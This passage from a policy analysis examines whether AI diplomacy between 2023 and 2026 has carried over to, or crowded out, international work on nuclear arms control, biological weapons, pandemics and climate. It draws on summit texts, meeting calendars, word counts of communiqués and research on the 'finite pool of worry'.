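The drafts of 2026 give this worry some support. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft omitted the first draft's references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START and a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. It gave more detail on crisis communications and contacts between militaries. It also used the term "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states that includes Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, objected that this would let the nuclear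 powers attach more conditions to disarmament. The coalition argued that disarmament should not have to wait for "a speculative state of so-called strategic stability".

AI had only a small part in this change. It does not appear to have crowded out disarmament, since the wording on both shrank. The first revision added AI to only one of its more than 70 paragraphs. As the draft was cut from 14 pages to eight, it lost the promise of human control and many of the disarmament commitments. Of the AI wording, only a vague reference to discussing new technology remained, among the risk-reduction measures.

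A better explanation is that the nuclear powers did not want new obligations of either kind. Flatoff and Kimball write that the five, despite their disagreements, "worked together to methodically eliminate" more specific commitments on reducing the number and role of their weapons. They do not say that the five did the same to the AI paragraph. But their account shows that rivals could cooperate at the conference when their interests coincided, without necessarily helping anyone else.

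The states most committed to disarmament do not appear to regard AI as a distraction. Mexico, for example, belongs to the New Agenda Coalition and also helped lead the work on resolution 80/23. The resolution states that risk reduction is no substitute for disarmament, and it describes human control as a rule for the period before nuclear weapons are eliminated. This wording is meant to prevent a nuclear power from presenting the rule as approval of nuclear use so long as a person gives the order.

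There is little evidence that AI used up time either. The General Assembly committee that handles disarmament adopted 63 texts in autumn 2025, at least three of which concerned military AI or autonomous weapons. It still finished a day early, with five fewer plenary meetings than planned. The work on AI evidently did not prevent the committee from finishing its older business, though it may have strained small delegations, whose few diplomats have to follow every subject.

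The risk of substitution could grow before the next review conference, in 2031. By then the nuclear powers may have an AI incident channel and a series of talks on nuclear risks to report, but no new limits on their arsenals. Preparatory meetings, which begin in 2028, will show whether those governments present such talks as progress towards disarmament. If they do, and use the talks to resist demands for reductions, the New Agenda Coalition's complaint will apply to AI much more strongly than it did in 2026.

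## Has AI diplomacy reached pandemic and climate cooperation?

AI diplomacy has extended to biological weapons, but apparently not to the Pandemic Agreement. Governments repeatedly warn that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, and a few allies now test models together for this risk. AI is also a regular subject at UN climate conferences, mostly because climate and telecommunications officials introduced it themselves. US–China relations improved in 2026 and the two governments restarted their AI talks, but they announced no new agreement on pandemics or climate change.

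### What the AI summits agreed

The summits have dealt with biology and energy very unevenly.

| Summit | On biological misuse | On energy and climate | Endorsed by the US and China? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Especially concerned about biotechnology | Clean energy and climate listed among AI's possible benefits | Both |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | Models could help non-state groups make biological weapons | Encouragement to use less energy, for example with low-power chips | US only |
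| Paris, 2025 | Not mentioned | AI should be sustainable, with an observatory on its energy use | China only |
| New Delhi, 2026 | General language on secure and trustworthy AI | Encouragement to make AI more energy-efficient | Both |

The Seoul text is the most specific on biology and mentions the Biological Weapons Convention, but China did not endorse it. The two texts that both rivals accepted are vaguer, much as at the nuclear conference, where agreement was also widest on the least demanding wording.

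Companies promised more. In July 2023, seven American developers told the White House that they would test their models for risks, including biological ones. At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stricter safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The summit was only partly responsible for these safeguards, since both companies had already written risk frameworks in 2023.

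Joint testing is the clearest result for governments. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 the institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly for its biological capabilities. That month the American institute also formed a national security task force with the departments of defense, energy and homeland security, and with the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

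This is carry-over, because organisations set up to deal with AI now also address the risk of biological weapons. But it happened between close allies, and it involved weapons specialists and laboratory scientists more than the health officials who negotiate over outbreaks. China's official AI safety framework of September 2025 also warns that models could spread knowledge of biological weapons. Haas thought shared knowledge of this kind made links between issues last, but Washington and Beijing have not yet based any cooperation on it.

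### Trump's plan for the Biological Weapons Convention

Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but no independent inspectors. The parties spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, and successive American governments continued to oppose the idea.

It was therefore a surprise when Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave the subject less than two minutes. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the disarmament blog The Trench, found little substance in his remarks. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) advised the parties to stop analysing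 the details and use the political opening.

Fluegel's advice was sensible, since an American president had just spoken in favour of checking compliance. But the hard part of verification has always been getting inspectors into laboratories. Software can help analysts sort through what governments disclose, but governments would still have to negotiate the right of entry with one another, and with drug companies that want to protect their secrets.

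Negotiators have shown little public sign of taking up Trump's system. The parties had set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen the convention, and compliance and verification was already one of its seven subjects. The group met for the ninth time in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports progress on a different subject, a body to review new science for the parties. Delegates agreed on some details, such as how often the body would report, but remained far apart on whether states may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The group had five negotiating days left, starting on 7 December, to finish its recommendations for the 2027 review conference.

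Trump's proposal has so far amounted only to a mention of AI in biological arms control. The scientific body is a more plausible example of AI diplomacy reaching this field, because it could study AI along with other new technology. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, has held meetings on how science could strengthen the convention (Lopez Conte, 2026, *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*). *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), also from UNIDIR, lists AI-enabled risks among the threats that the parties should address, together with attacks on agriculture and materiel. But scientific review was on the working group's list eleven months before the first AI summit, so AI has given supporters of such review another argument for something they already wanted.

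Some people would go further and negotiate a separate agreement on AI and biological weapons. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, calls such proposals "disconnected from reality". That may be too harsh, given that allied governments already test models together, but a new treaty would add little to the law because the Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons however their makers design them. The convention lacks a way to catch a government that cheats, and creating one would be even harder if each side also had to show its rivals what its models could do.

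### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks that began well before the Bletchley summit. Countries cannot sign it yet because the members left one annex for later. The annex would set up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In return, participating drug companies would have to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produce them during a pandemic, and donate at least half of that share. Once the annex is finished, the agreement still needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

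Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026 but missed the deadline. The main argument is between countries that expect to supply samples and countries with large drug industries. Developing countries came to the September round united in wanting binding contracts with the companies, according to Cullinan (2026), in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. Many of them had waited a long time for Covid-19 vaccines and did not want to rely on goodwill again. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, adds several narrower disputes from the same round:

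- which pathogens the system should cover, and whether to leave out influenza viruses
- what a country must do when it detects one of them
- which laboratories and sequence databases may take part
- who should sit on the advisory group, and whom it should report to

Delegates described the mood as calm, and the next round went better. After two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes spoke of considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Member states now aim to submit the annex to the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

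None of these disputes came from AI, and nobody involved has credited AI talks with the progress in November. It is also hard to see how US–China talks on AI could settle them. The disputes are mostly between richer and poorer countries, and even very good relations between Washington and Beijing would not guarantee that a European company delivers its vaccines to Kenya. In January 2025, Trump also ordered American officials to stop negotiating on the agreement.

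AI could still enter the annex another way, because companies that train biological models use genetic sequences. In 2024, governments agreed that businesses profiting from such data should contribute to a biodiversity fund, and they listed AI services among the relevant industries. But they included AI companies as commercial users of the data, and didn't need any agreement about the risks of AI to do so.

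The UN also adopted its political declaration on pandemics without much attention to AI. A passage in the July draft, United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), lists disasters, climate change, conflicts and debt among the things that have strained countries' preparations, but not AI. Governments were due to approve the declaration by consensus on 25 September 2026, but the United States and a few others objected. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina and Israel joining the United States against. The United States objected to the declaration's "divisive ideologies" and its references to the annex, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

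### Health cooperation between the United States and China

The timing of that failed consensus counts against the expectation that AI talks, or even a general thaw, will improve cooperation on everything. It failed on 25 September, the last day of Xi's state visit to Washington, which produced the AI dialogue. China neither opposed the declaration in October nor abstained. Within a few weeks, the American government agreed to talk to China about AI accidents and refused to join China and 152 other countries in a non-binding text on pandemics.

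In 2014, the White House listed Ebola among the challenges it shared with China. When Xi visited in 2026, Ebola was spreading in Congo in what Peltz (2026), in *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness*, calls the fastest-growing outbreak of the disease in history. Xinhua's list of eight results from the visit includes two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo, but no work on Ebola or any other infectious disease. The closest item to health is joint police work against illegal drugs. Doctors from the two countries may well be cooperating in Congo anyway, since a summit list includes only what leaders want to advertise. But the list shows that neither AI talks nor warmer relations made health a priority for the leaders.

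Much of the older cooperation has also gone. Trump ordered the US to leave the WHO, citing its handling of Covid-19 and how little China paid towards its budget, and the departure took effect in January 2026. In May 2025 China promised the WHO an extra $500 million over five years, and the American government has since sought pathogen samples through its own agreements with individual countries, mainly in Africa. The two powers are now working through different channels, and the American agreements could weaken the annex by giving countries another partner to trade their samples with.

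Research ties have narrowed too. In 2025 the US government stopped funding risky virus research in China and barred researchers there from some American biomedical databases. Rivalry over AI, though not AI diplomacy itself, may have made cooperation on health slightly harder. When President Biden ordered limits on transfers of sensitive data in February 2024, one of the reasons was that rival governments could use AI to analyse Americans' health and genetic records. Suspicion about the origins of Covid-19 and ordinary fears of spying probably mattered more.

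One older arrangement, the 1979 science agreement between the United States and China, survived. In December 2024 the two governments extended it for five years, after limiting it to basic research and excluding critical and emerging technologies such as AI. They protected the rest of the cooperation partly by keeping AI out of it. In May 2026 Wang Yi included public health in a list of fields for more exchanges, but nothing visible has followed so far.

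### AI at the climate conferences

The UN climate conferences (COPs) took up AI through bodies that negotiators had created in 2010 to help poorer countries get clean technology. These bodies started an initiative on using AI for climate action, and the Dubai conference included the initiative in its decisions in December 2023. A year later, the hosts of the Baku conference issued a declaration on "green digital action".

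COP30, held in Belém in November 2025, adopted a programme to help countries put climate technology into use, continuing work begun in Dubai. Organisations at the conference also launched an institute to teach people in developing countries how to use AI for climate projects. This was mostly existing work on technology and training with AI added, and no AI summit had requested it.

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, gave AI much more prominence. On 16 November the Turkish presidency and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), launched a pledge to use AI for climate action and to limit the damage AI itself does. Global Issues' *COP31 enters decisive week as climate talks face political test* (2026) reports 80 endorsements and 271 commitments. The presidency promoted a separate AI-Enabled Cleantech Initiative, according to Hindustan Times' *COP31 pushes industrial electrification,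 responsible AI as climate priorities* (2026).

COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* describes its aims as voluntary and creating no new obligations. Businesses and cities could endorse it as well as governments, so its 80 endorsements are weak evidence of what governments will do. The pledge notes that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, but the companies whose data centres matter most largely did not endorse it, according to the bdnews24 article *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). WRI, an American environmental research group, called for the accountability that the pledge lacked in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026).

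The pledge's wording suggests that it came mainly from climate diplomacy. Its preamble mostly recalls earlier climate decisions and the Baku declaration. A footnote lists a few agreements from elsewhere, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, but none from the AI summits. Because the recommendation is an agreement between governments on rules for AI, AI diplomacy did carry over slightly into the pledge.

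The Antalya pledge has two weak links to the Paris summit. ITU launched a coalition for sustainable AI there with France and the UN's environment agency, and the International Energy Agency, which supplied the pledge's figure on data centres, was a partner in the summit's energy observatory. But ITU had been promoting green digital policy at climate conferences since 2023, and the energy agency held its own conference on AI two months before the Paris summit, so both would probably have contributed to a similar pledge without the summit. The pledge seems to relabel existing work, with AI diplomacy adding slightly to its momentum.

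The pledge did not help the main negotiations, which were deadlocked over finance, fossil fuels and help for countries adapting to climate change when it was launched. The conference overran by two days and ended without its overall agreement, the "Antalya pact". Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which lacked a clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, put most of the blame on the EU and write that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak terms on finance. Both accounts describe a dispute over fossil fuels and money, though they disagree about who was at fault.

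AI does not seem to have done much harm in Antalya either. The distraction that campaigners there warned about was the proposed pact, not AI. Delegates also adopted seven decisions on technology, the most important of which decided who would host the UN's climate technology centre.

### Climate in the US–China texts of 2026

Climate has almost disappeared from relations between the United States and China, the two largest emitters. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement and Trump ordered its withdrawal from the underlying 1992 convention. The Chinese list of results from September does not mention climate. The closest item in the American account is a coal purchase. The White House said that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. This should barely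 affect emissions, because China burns more than 4 billion tonnes a year and the American coal would mostly replace coal from elsewhere.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while ministers in Antalya were trying to save the pact. The Chinese account of the meeting covers AI safety but not climate, and the declaration they issued with Putin that day deals with the supply of petroleum products. If AI talks between rivals helped climate cooperation, the effect could have appeared that week, but these two documents give no evidence of it.

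The improvement in relations led to agreements on subjects that the Trump administration already wanted to pursue, such as trade, drugs and AI. It did not extend to climate or pandemics, where the administration had left the main institutions. American domestic politics explains the outcome on climate and pandemics better than anything that happened between the two countries.

Some of the earlier cooperation has lasted without talks. At Sunnylands in 2023, China promised that its 2035 climate target would cover all greenhouse gases. Xi announced such a target, a cut of 7–10% from peak emissions, in September 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement. Many experts thought the cut too small, but China kept its promise to include all greenhouse gases even though the United States no longer had a climate envoy to press for it.

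## Does AI take the time of leaders and diplomats from other catastrophic risks?

AI meetings take a little of leaders' time and probably rather more of small diplomatic missions' time. There is no good evidence yet that these meetings have stopped a government from doing important work on nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The official texts from US–China summits have given more space to AI and less to climate and health, but AI does not seem to have caused the decline in the other two.

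### Why attention runs short

A government can work on hundreds of subjects at once because each has its own office. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner call this parallel processing. A president or prime minister, however, takes up one subject at a time. Most decisions never reach the leader, but large policy changes usually do, because they need money, a new law or a concession that only the leader can authorise.

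The same warning can therefore succeed in a quiet month and fail during a war. When leaders neglect a subject, officials keep following old instructions, and errors build up until the leader has to make a large correction. If AI is taking leaders' attention from other dangers, some of the damage may appear only years later. Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, notes that researchers know a lot about how subjects reach the point of decision, but less about how this narrowing to a few subjects affects which ones get attention afterwards.

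Ministries run out of capacity too, and this can happen suddenly. Suppose a diplomat handles requests one at a time, and the requests arrive irregularly and take half a day each on average. Let *b* be the share of the diplomat's time that is busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait before the diplomat starts on a request is *b*/(1 − *b*) times the average handling time.

| Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait after AI adds 10 percentage points |
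| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.5 days | 0.75 days |
| 80% | 2 days | 4.5 days |

The same amount of AI work delays every subject on a diplomat's desk by a quarter of a day in a well-staffed office and by two and a half days in a stretched one. Real diplomats often skip meetings instead of letting work pile up, so a small state may lose its say on a subject without any visible delay.

### The calendar from 2023 to 2026

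The main AI meetings are short compared with the older ones.

| Year | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pandemics | Climate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | The Hague (military), 15–16 February; Bletchley Park, 1–2 November | NPT preparatory session, 31 July–11 August | World Health Assembly, 21–30 May | Dubai, 30 November–13 December |
| 2024 | Seoul, 21–22 May; Seoul (military), 9–10 September | NPT preparatory session, 22 July–2 August | Treaty talks, including 20–24 May and 9–20 September | Baku, 11–24 November |
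| 2025 | Paris, 10–11 February | NPT preparatory session, 28 April–9 May | World Health Assembly, 19–27 May | Belém, 10–22 November |
| 2026 | A Coruña (military), 4–5 February; New Delhi, February; UN Global Dialogue, July | NPT review conference, 27 April–22 May | World Health Assembly, May; talks on the treaty annex | Antalya, November |

Several AI summits coincided with important dates in diplomacy on pandemics and nuclear weapons. The Seoul AI summit in May 2024 fell in the last week of pandemic treaty talks before the original deadline, which negotiators missed. The military AI summit that September coincided with another round of the same talks. In February 2026, the New START nuclear treaty expired on the second day of the A Coruña summit on military AI.

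None of these overlaps seems to have caused a failure. Health negotiators were in Geneva and had no reason to be in Seoul. New START depended on Trump and Putin, neither of whom went to A Coruña. Putin had offered months earlier to keep observing the treaty's limits for another year, so the two presidents had plenty of time to agree if both wanted to.

The AI summits have also taken little time from the leaders who matter most here. Biden, Trump and Xi did not attend any of the four main summits in person. Biden sent Vice-President Kamala Harris to Bletchley Park, Trump sent Vice-President JD Vance to Paris, and the leaders' session in Seoul took place online.

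Diplomacy on AI, climate and arms control went well in parallel in the first week of November 2023. China sent a different official to each meeting, and the AI summit did not prevent the other two. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, attended the AI summit at Bletchley Park. Two days after it ended, Xie Zhenhua began climate talks with John Kerry in California. On 6 November Sun Xiaobo, China's arms control director, met the American official Mallory Stewart in Washington for the two countries' first arms control talks in years.

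Military AI is the main exception. Stewart's bureau at the State Department was responsible for arms control and also ran an American declaration on the military use of AI. In Geneva, the diplomats who cover autonomous weapons often cover nuclear and biological weapons too. In the summer of 2024, their meetings included two weeks on the NPT, a week on the Biological Weapons Convention and, immediately afterwards, a week on autonomous weapons. But the growth of AI diplomacy has not added to the time scheduled for formal talks on autonomous weapons, which took ten working days in 2022, before the AI summits began, and ten again in 2026.

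The UN's annual gathering of leaders in New York has a much more crowded schedule. On three successive days in September 2025, AI competed for time with another danger or health problem.

| Day | AI | Elsewhere at the UN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 September | Security Council debate | Leaders' event on new climate targets |
| 25 September | Launch of the Global Dialogue | Leaders' meeting on chronic disease and mental health |
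| 26 September | Security Council debate resumes | Meeting on eliminating nuclear weapons |

The Security Council debate was meant for senior people, and a United Nations document says the organisers wanted "high-level reflection" on AI and international security. A large country could send different ministers to each meeting, but a small delegation would have had to choose. The problem is older than AI diplomacy, though. The UN held a leaders' meeting on pandemics and a climate summit on the same day, 20 September 2023.

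### What leaders put in writing

The official accounts of meetings between two presidents give a rough measure of how long they discussed each subject. Each figure below is the number of words in sentences mainly about that subject, with its share of the whole text in brackets. "Mention" means the subject appears only in passing, usually in a list.

The 2015 and 2023 figures come from two White House documents, *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023). The figures for Lima in 2024 and Beijing in May 2026 also come from American accounts, while those for September 2026 come from the Chinese list that Xinhua published.

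| Text | Total words | AI | Climate | Health | Nuclear weapons and material |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House, September 2015 | About 2,000 | 0 | Separate statement | 141 (7%) | 61 (3%) |
| White House, November 2023 | About 970 | 21 (2%) | 69 (7%) | Mention | Mention |
| The White House, November 2024 | About 740 | 76 (10%) | Mention | 0 | 17 (2%) |
| The White House, May 2026 | About 430 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Iran and North Korea only |
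| Xinhua, September 2026 | About 380 | 45 (12%) | 0 | 0 | Iran only |

At first sight, AI seems to have crowded out climate and health. AI's share of the text rose from nothing to about an eighth, while climate and health disappeared. Between 2023 and 2024, AI and climate almost exactly swapped shares.

The May 2026 text is the best evidence against that reading. If AI had been pushing climate and health out of the text, they should have been more likely to return when AI was absent, but neither did. The American account covered other topics, including 36 words on beef. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, calls the Beijing meeting a "maintenance check" in which both sides put their economic truce first. Trump's election is also a simpler explanation for the sudden drop in climate content between 2023 and 2024. He had won eleven days before the Lima meeting, so any new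 climate promise from Biden would have been worth very little.

The whole agenda for state visits between China and the United States has shrunk, and that matters more than the addition of AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has nearly 50 items, including infectious disease, nuclear security, climate, stolen antiquities and a film for Disneyland. The Chinese list for the 2026 state visit has eight. AI is only one of the eight, so it can't account for the loss of about 40 others. Its place would matter more on such a short list if either government had been trying to add climate or health, but there is no sign that the Trump administration was.

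Word counts measure what governments chose to publicise, which may differ from what the leaders discussed. The American account of May 2026 leaves out the AI dialogue that the Chinese government said the two leaders had agreed to. The counts also understate attention to climate in 2015 and 2023, when the two governments issued separate climate statements. Length is a poor guide to importance, too. The 2015 American text has 117 words on wildlife trafficking, nearly twice as many as on nuclear security. Five texts from three presidents can show a large change but not what caused it.

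Other evidence about the 2026 meetings suggests that older issues also took up leaders' time. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, described Iran as the main national security issue occupying the administration. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that in Washington Trump also urged Xi to produce more refined petroleum, when high energy prices threatened to hurt Trump in the midterm elections. Before that summit, *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026), from CSIS, another American think tank, listed the expected subjects as trade, investment, AI, Taiwan and the war with Iran. One CSIS analyst worried that maritime disputes would be left out. Space on the agenda was evidently limited and AI took some of it, but the war, a trade truce and Taiwan would have filled most of the meeting anyway.

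### Speeches, the G7 and the G20

Speeches at the UN General Assembly cover many more countries, but the available counts do not form a series over time. The Digital Watch Observatory, which tracks digital policy, counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI in 2023. All digital subjects made up 2.51% of the words spoken that year. UN Geneva's *AI reveals world's top 3 universal concerns* (2023) reports that climate, development and peace were the top three concerns in the same year's speeches.

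AI became more prominent in 2024, but wars, humanitarian emergencies, climate and development still dominated the UN General Assembly's high-level week, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. In 2025, 151 of 191 speeches mentioned Gaza or Palestine, according to Crisis Group's *Sobre la paz y seguridad en la Asamblea General de la ONU* (2025). These studies used different methods, so they can't show whether AI grew at the expense of any other subject. They do suggest that wars competed for leaders' attention far more than AI did. Mentioning AI in a speech also takes little effort, so it is weak evidence of how much time a government spends on it.

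Evidence from the G7 and G20, two clubs of large economies, is mixed. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, the G7 leaders started a process on rules for advanced AI and issued their first statement devoted to nuclear disarmament. They issued the disarmament statement because Japan was hosting them in Hiroshima, but they clearly had time for both subjects.

At their June 2025 summit in Canada, the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and a charter on wildfires that avoided the subject of climate change. For its 2026 G20 presidency, the American government kept new technology among its few priorities and dropped the working groups on health and the environment. These choices are weak evidence that AI crowds out other risks, because the Trump administration disliked most climate diplomacy whether or not AI was on the agenda. The Canadian hosts were trying to avoid a public split with Trump,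 and the American hosts were following their own preferences.

### New offices and lost posts

Foreign ministries have created posts for AI, often by adapting older ones. Denmark has had an ambassador to the technology industry since 2017. Kenya appointed a special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, in 2023. For the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, who had previously run the mobile phone industry's trade association. Appointments like Bouverot's bring in people from outside diplomacy, so they don't take anyone away from nuclear or health work.

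Amandeep Gill is an experienced arms control diplomat who now spends much of his time on AI. He was India's disarmament ambassador in Geneva and chaired the UN talks on autonomous weapons, then became the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology in 2022. But he left the disarmament post in 2018, well before governments became interested in AI summits.

The largest upheaval was at the US State Department, which laid off more than 1,300 people in July 2025 as part of a reorganisation.

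| Subject | What the department did |
| --- | --- |
| Arms control | Merged the bureau for arms control with the one for non-proliferation |
| Climate | Closed the climate envoy's office and the office that negotiated at UN climate conferences |
| Health | Kept the bureau for health security and gave it the remaining health programmes of USAID, the foreign aid agency |
| AI | Created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which covers AI and cyberattacks, but cut staff in the bureau for digital policy |

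The US State Department's reorganisation added a bureau for AI and removed one for arms control. This is the strongest sign in any foreign ministry that AI is crowding out other risks, and the AI and arms control bureaus now compete for the same under secretary's time. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio justified the reorganisation by calling the whole department "bloated", and the layoffs included people who worked on AI. The climate offices would very probably have closed anyway, since the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement.

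The State Department could have kept its older experts and still built an AI office, but many small countries don't have that choice. Some cannot afford their own offices in Geneva or New York and work from shared ones that the Commonwealth runs for its smallest members. In a mission of three or four diplomats, the same person may cover disarmament, health and technology. Such a mission is in the lower row of the queue table, where a modest amount of AI work can cause long delays in its other work.

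The UN has limited this burden in some ways. Member states scheduled the first Global Dialogue alongside an existing technology conference in Geneva, and next year's alongside a science forum in New York, so delegates can combine the trips. The 40 members of the scientific panel serve as individuals rather than as government representatives, so the panel's work takes little of diplomats' time. But governments still have to read its reports and prepare positions on them. No public survey seems to show how many hours small missions spend on AI, or which meetings they miss as a result. Such a survey would cost little and would be more informative than further counts of words in communiqués.

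### Do AI talks bring in other people?

Defenders of AI diplomacy can fairly reply that much of the work falls on officials who would never have negotiated over nuclear weapons or vaccines. Technology ministers led most delegations at Bletchley Park. In *Setting the Scene*, a United Nations transcript from the first Global Dialogue, an opening speaker thanks coordinators from ITU, which deals with telecommunications, and UNESCO, which deals with education and science. Both agencies had worked on AI for years.

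The US–China dialogue on AI in 2026 probably took time from trade policy and financial sanctions, not from nuclear diplomacy. Treasury Secretary Bessent led the American side, and those two subjects already took up much of his time, so an AI meeting may have replaced another meeting on tariffs. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that China planned to spend about a month deciding which ministries should take part, and that it wanted technical exchanges instead of political ones.

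When technology and finance officials run the AI talks, arms control specialists are free for other work, but the officials have few ways to pass on what they learn to them. Talks on military AI, by contrast, occupy the people who work on nuclear weapons. They are therefore the part of AI diplomacy most likely to take those specialists' time, and also the most likely to be useful to them.

AI probably gave some leaders a reason to hold side meetings at the summits that would not otherwise have happened, but it is not why Trump and Xi met in 2026. They met because of their trade truce, an exchange of state visits and the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, and added AI to meetings they would have held anyway.

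The danger to work on other catastrophic risks would be greatest during an AI emergency. If a model caused a serious cyberattack in the same month that a new virus began to spread, both would need decisions from the same few leaders. An incident channel that let junior officials settle minor AI alerts on their own would give leaders more time to deal with the virus, but the channel could make the shortage of attention worse if every alert went up to the president.

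## Does worry about AI reduce concern about other dangers?

Worry about AI probably doesn't reduce concern about other dangers by much. When one danger has suddenly become more frightening, people have mostly kept worrying about the others but paid less attention to them. This evidence is indirect, because no published experiment seems to have tested whether warnings about AI change how people feel about pandemics, climate change or nuclear war.

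Public concern is one of the pressures on governments to negotiate. Fear of radioactive fallout helped build support for the test ban treaty of 1963, and anger about smog gave Chinese leaders a reason to make their climate deal with Obama. If voters had a fixed amount of concern, alarm about AI would weaken the pressure to negotiate on other dangers, even if diplomats had time for all of them.

### The finite pool of worry

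In 1991 the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer published studies of whether people would rather have two emotional events on the same day or on different days. People generally preferred to have two large losses on different days. Linville and Fischer suggested that people have limited emotional resources for coping with bad events, and that these resources take time to recover.

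Elke Weber, another psychologist, extended this idea from personal losses to public dangers. Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so greater worry about one danger leaves less for the rest. In *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, Weber (2006) advised campaigners to raise concern about global warming carefully, to avoid reducing concern about other risks. The same advice would apply to people who warn about AI.

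There is also a good argument that alarm about AI could make people more worried about nuclear war, if fear spreads from one danger to another. In experiments that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky published in 1983, people who read an upsetting account of one cause of death gave higher estimates of deaths from many other causes, including unrelated ones.

Concern about climate change fell in several countries after the 2008 recession. A finite pool of worry could explain this, but so could the emails stolen from climate scientists, which climate sceptics publicised in 2009, or widespread disappointment with that year's Copenhagen conference. Covid-19 was a much better test, because it frightened nearly everyone within a few weeks and had little to do with climate politics.

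### Climate concern during the pandemic

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and questioned 1,858 of them again in June 2020, during lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was and five about whether it was real and caused by humans.

Of the four questions on seriousness, only the one about the danger to "you and your family" showed a clear change, a fall of 0.10 points on a five-point scale. On four of the other five questions, people had become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real or caused by humans. Even in lockdown, 55% called climate change a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, while 33% said the reverse. On the UK's future, people were almost evenly split.

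The study mostly measured beliefs, and a person can think a danger is serious without feeling worried about it. Climate protests and the Australian wildfires took place between the two surveys and could have offset some of the pandemic's effect. But few respondents had joined the protests, and the views of those who had heard about these events did not change in a noticeably different way from those of other respondents.

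In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) measured worry more directly by asking people in the United States, Italy and China how worried they were about several threats. They also asked how much attention people paid to those threats, and tracked Twitter and the news. As worry about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. Repeated surveys of a large group of Americans showed the same pattern. An earlier poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), also reports this pattern for terrorism.

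People who were more worried about Covid-19 also tended to be more worried about climate change. Sisco and colleagues found that believing the two were connected did not fully explain this relationship. It fits less well with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry than with the idea that fear of one danger spreads to others.

Attention to climate change fell sharply during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues counted about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. Tweets about Covid-19 made up only about 1.5% of the total, far too few to have caused this drop by diluting the climate share. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* that sharing of climate stories on American Facebook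 fell by 80% in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly during that autumn's wildfires, so people could still return to the subject when an event prompted them.

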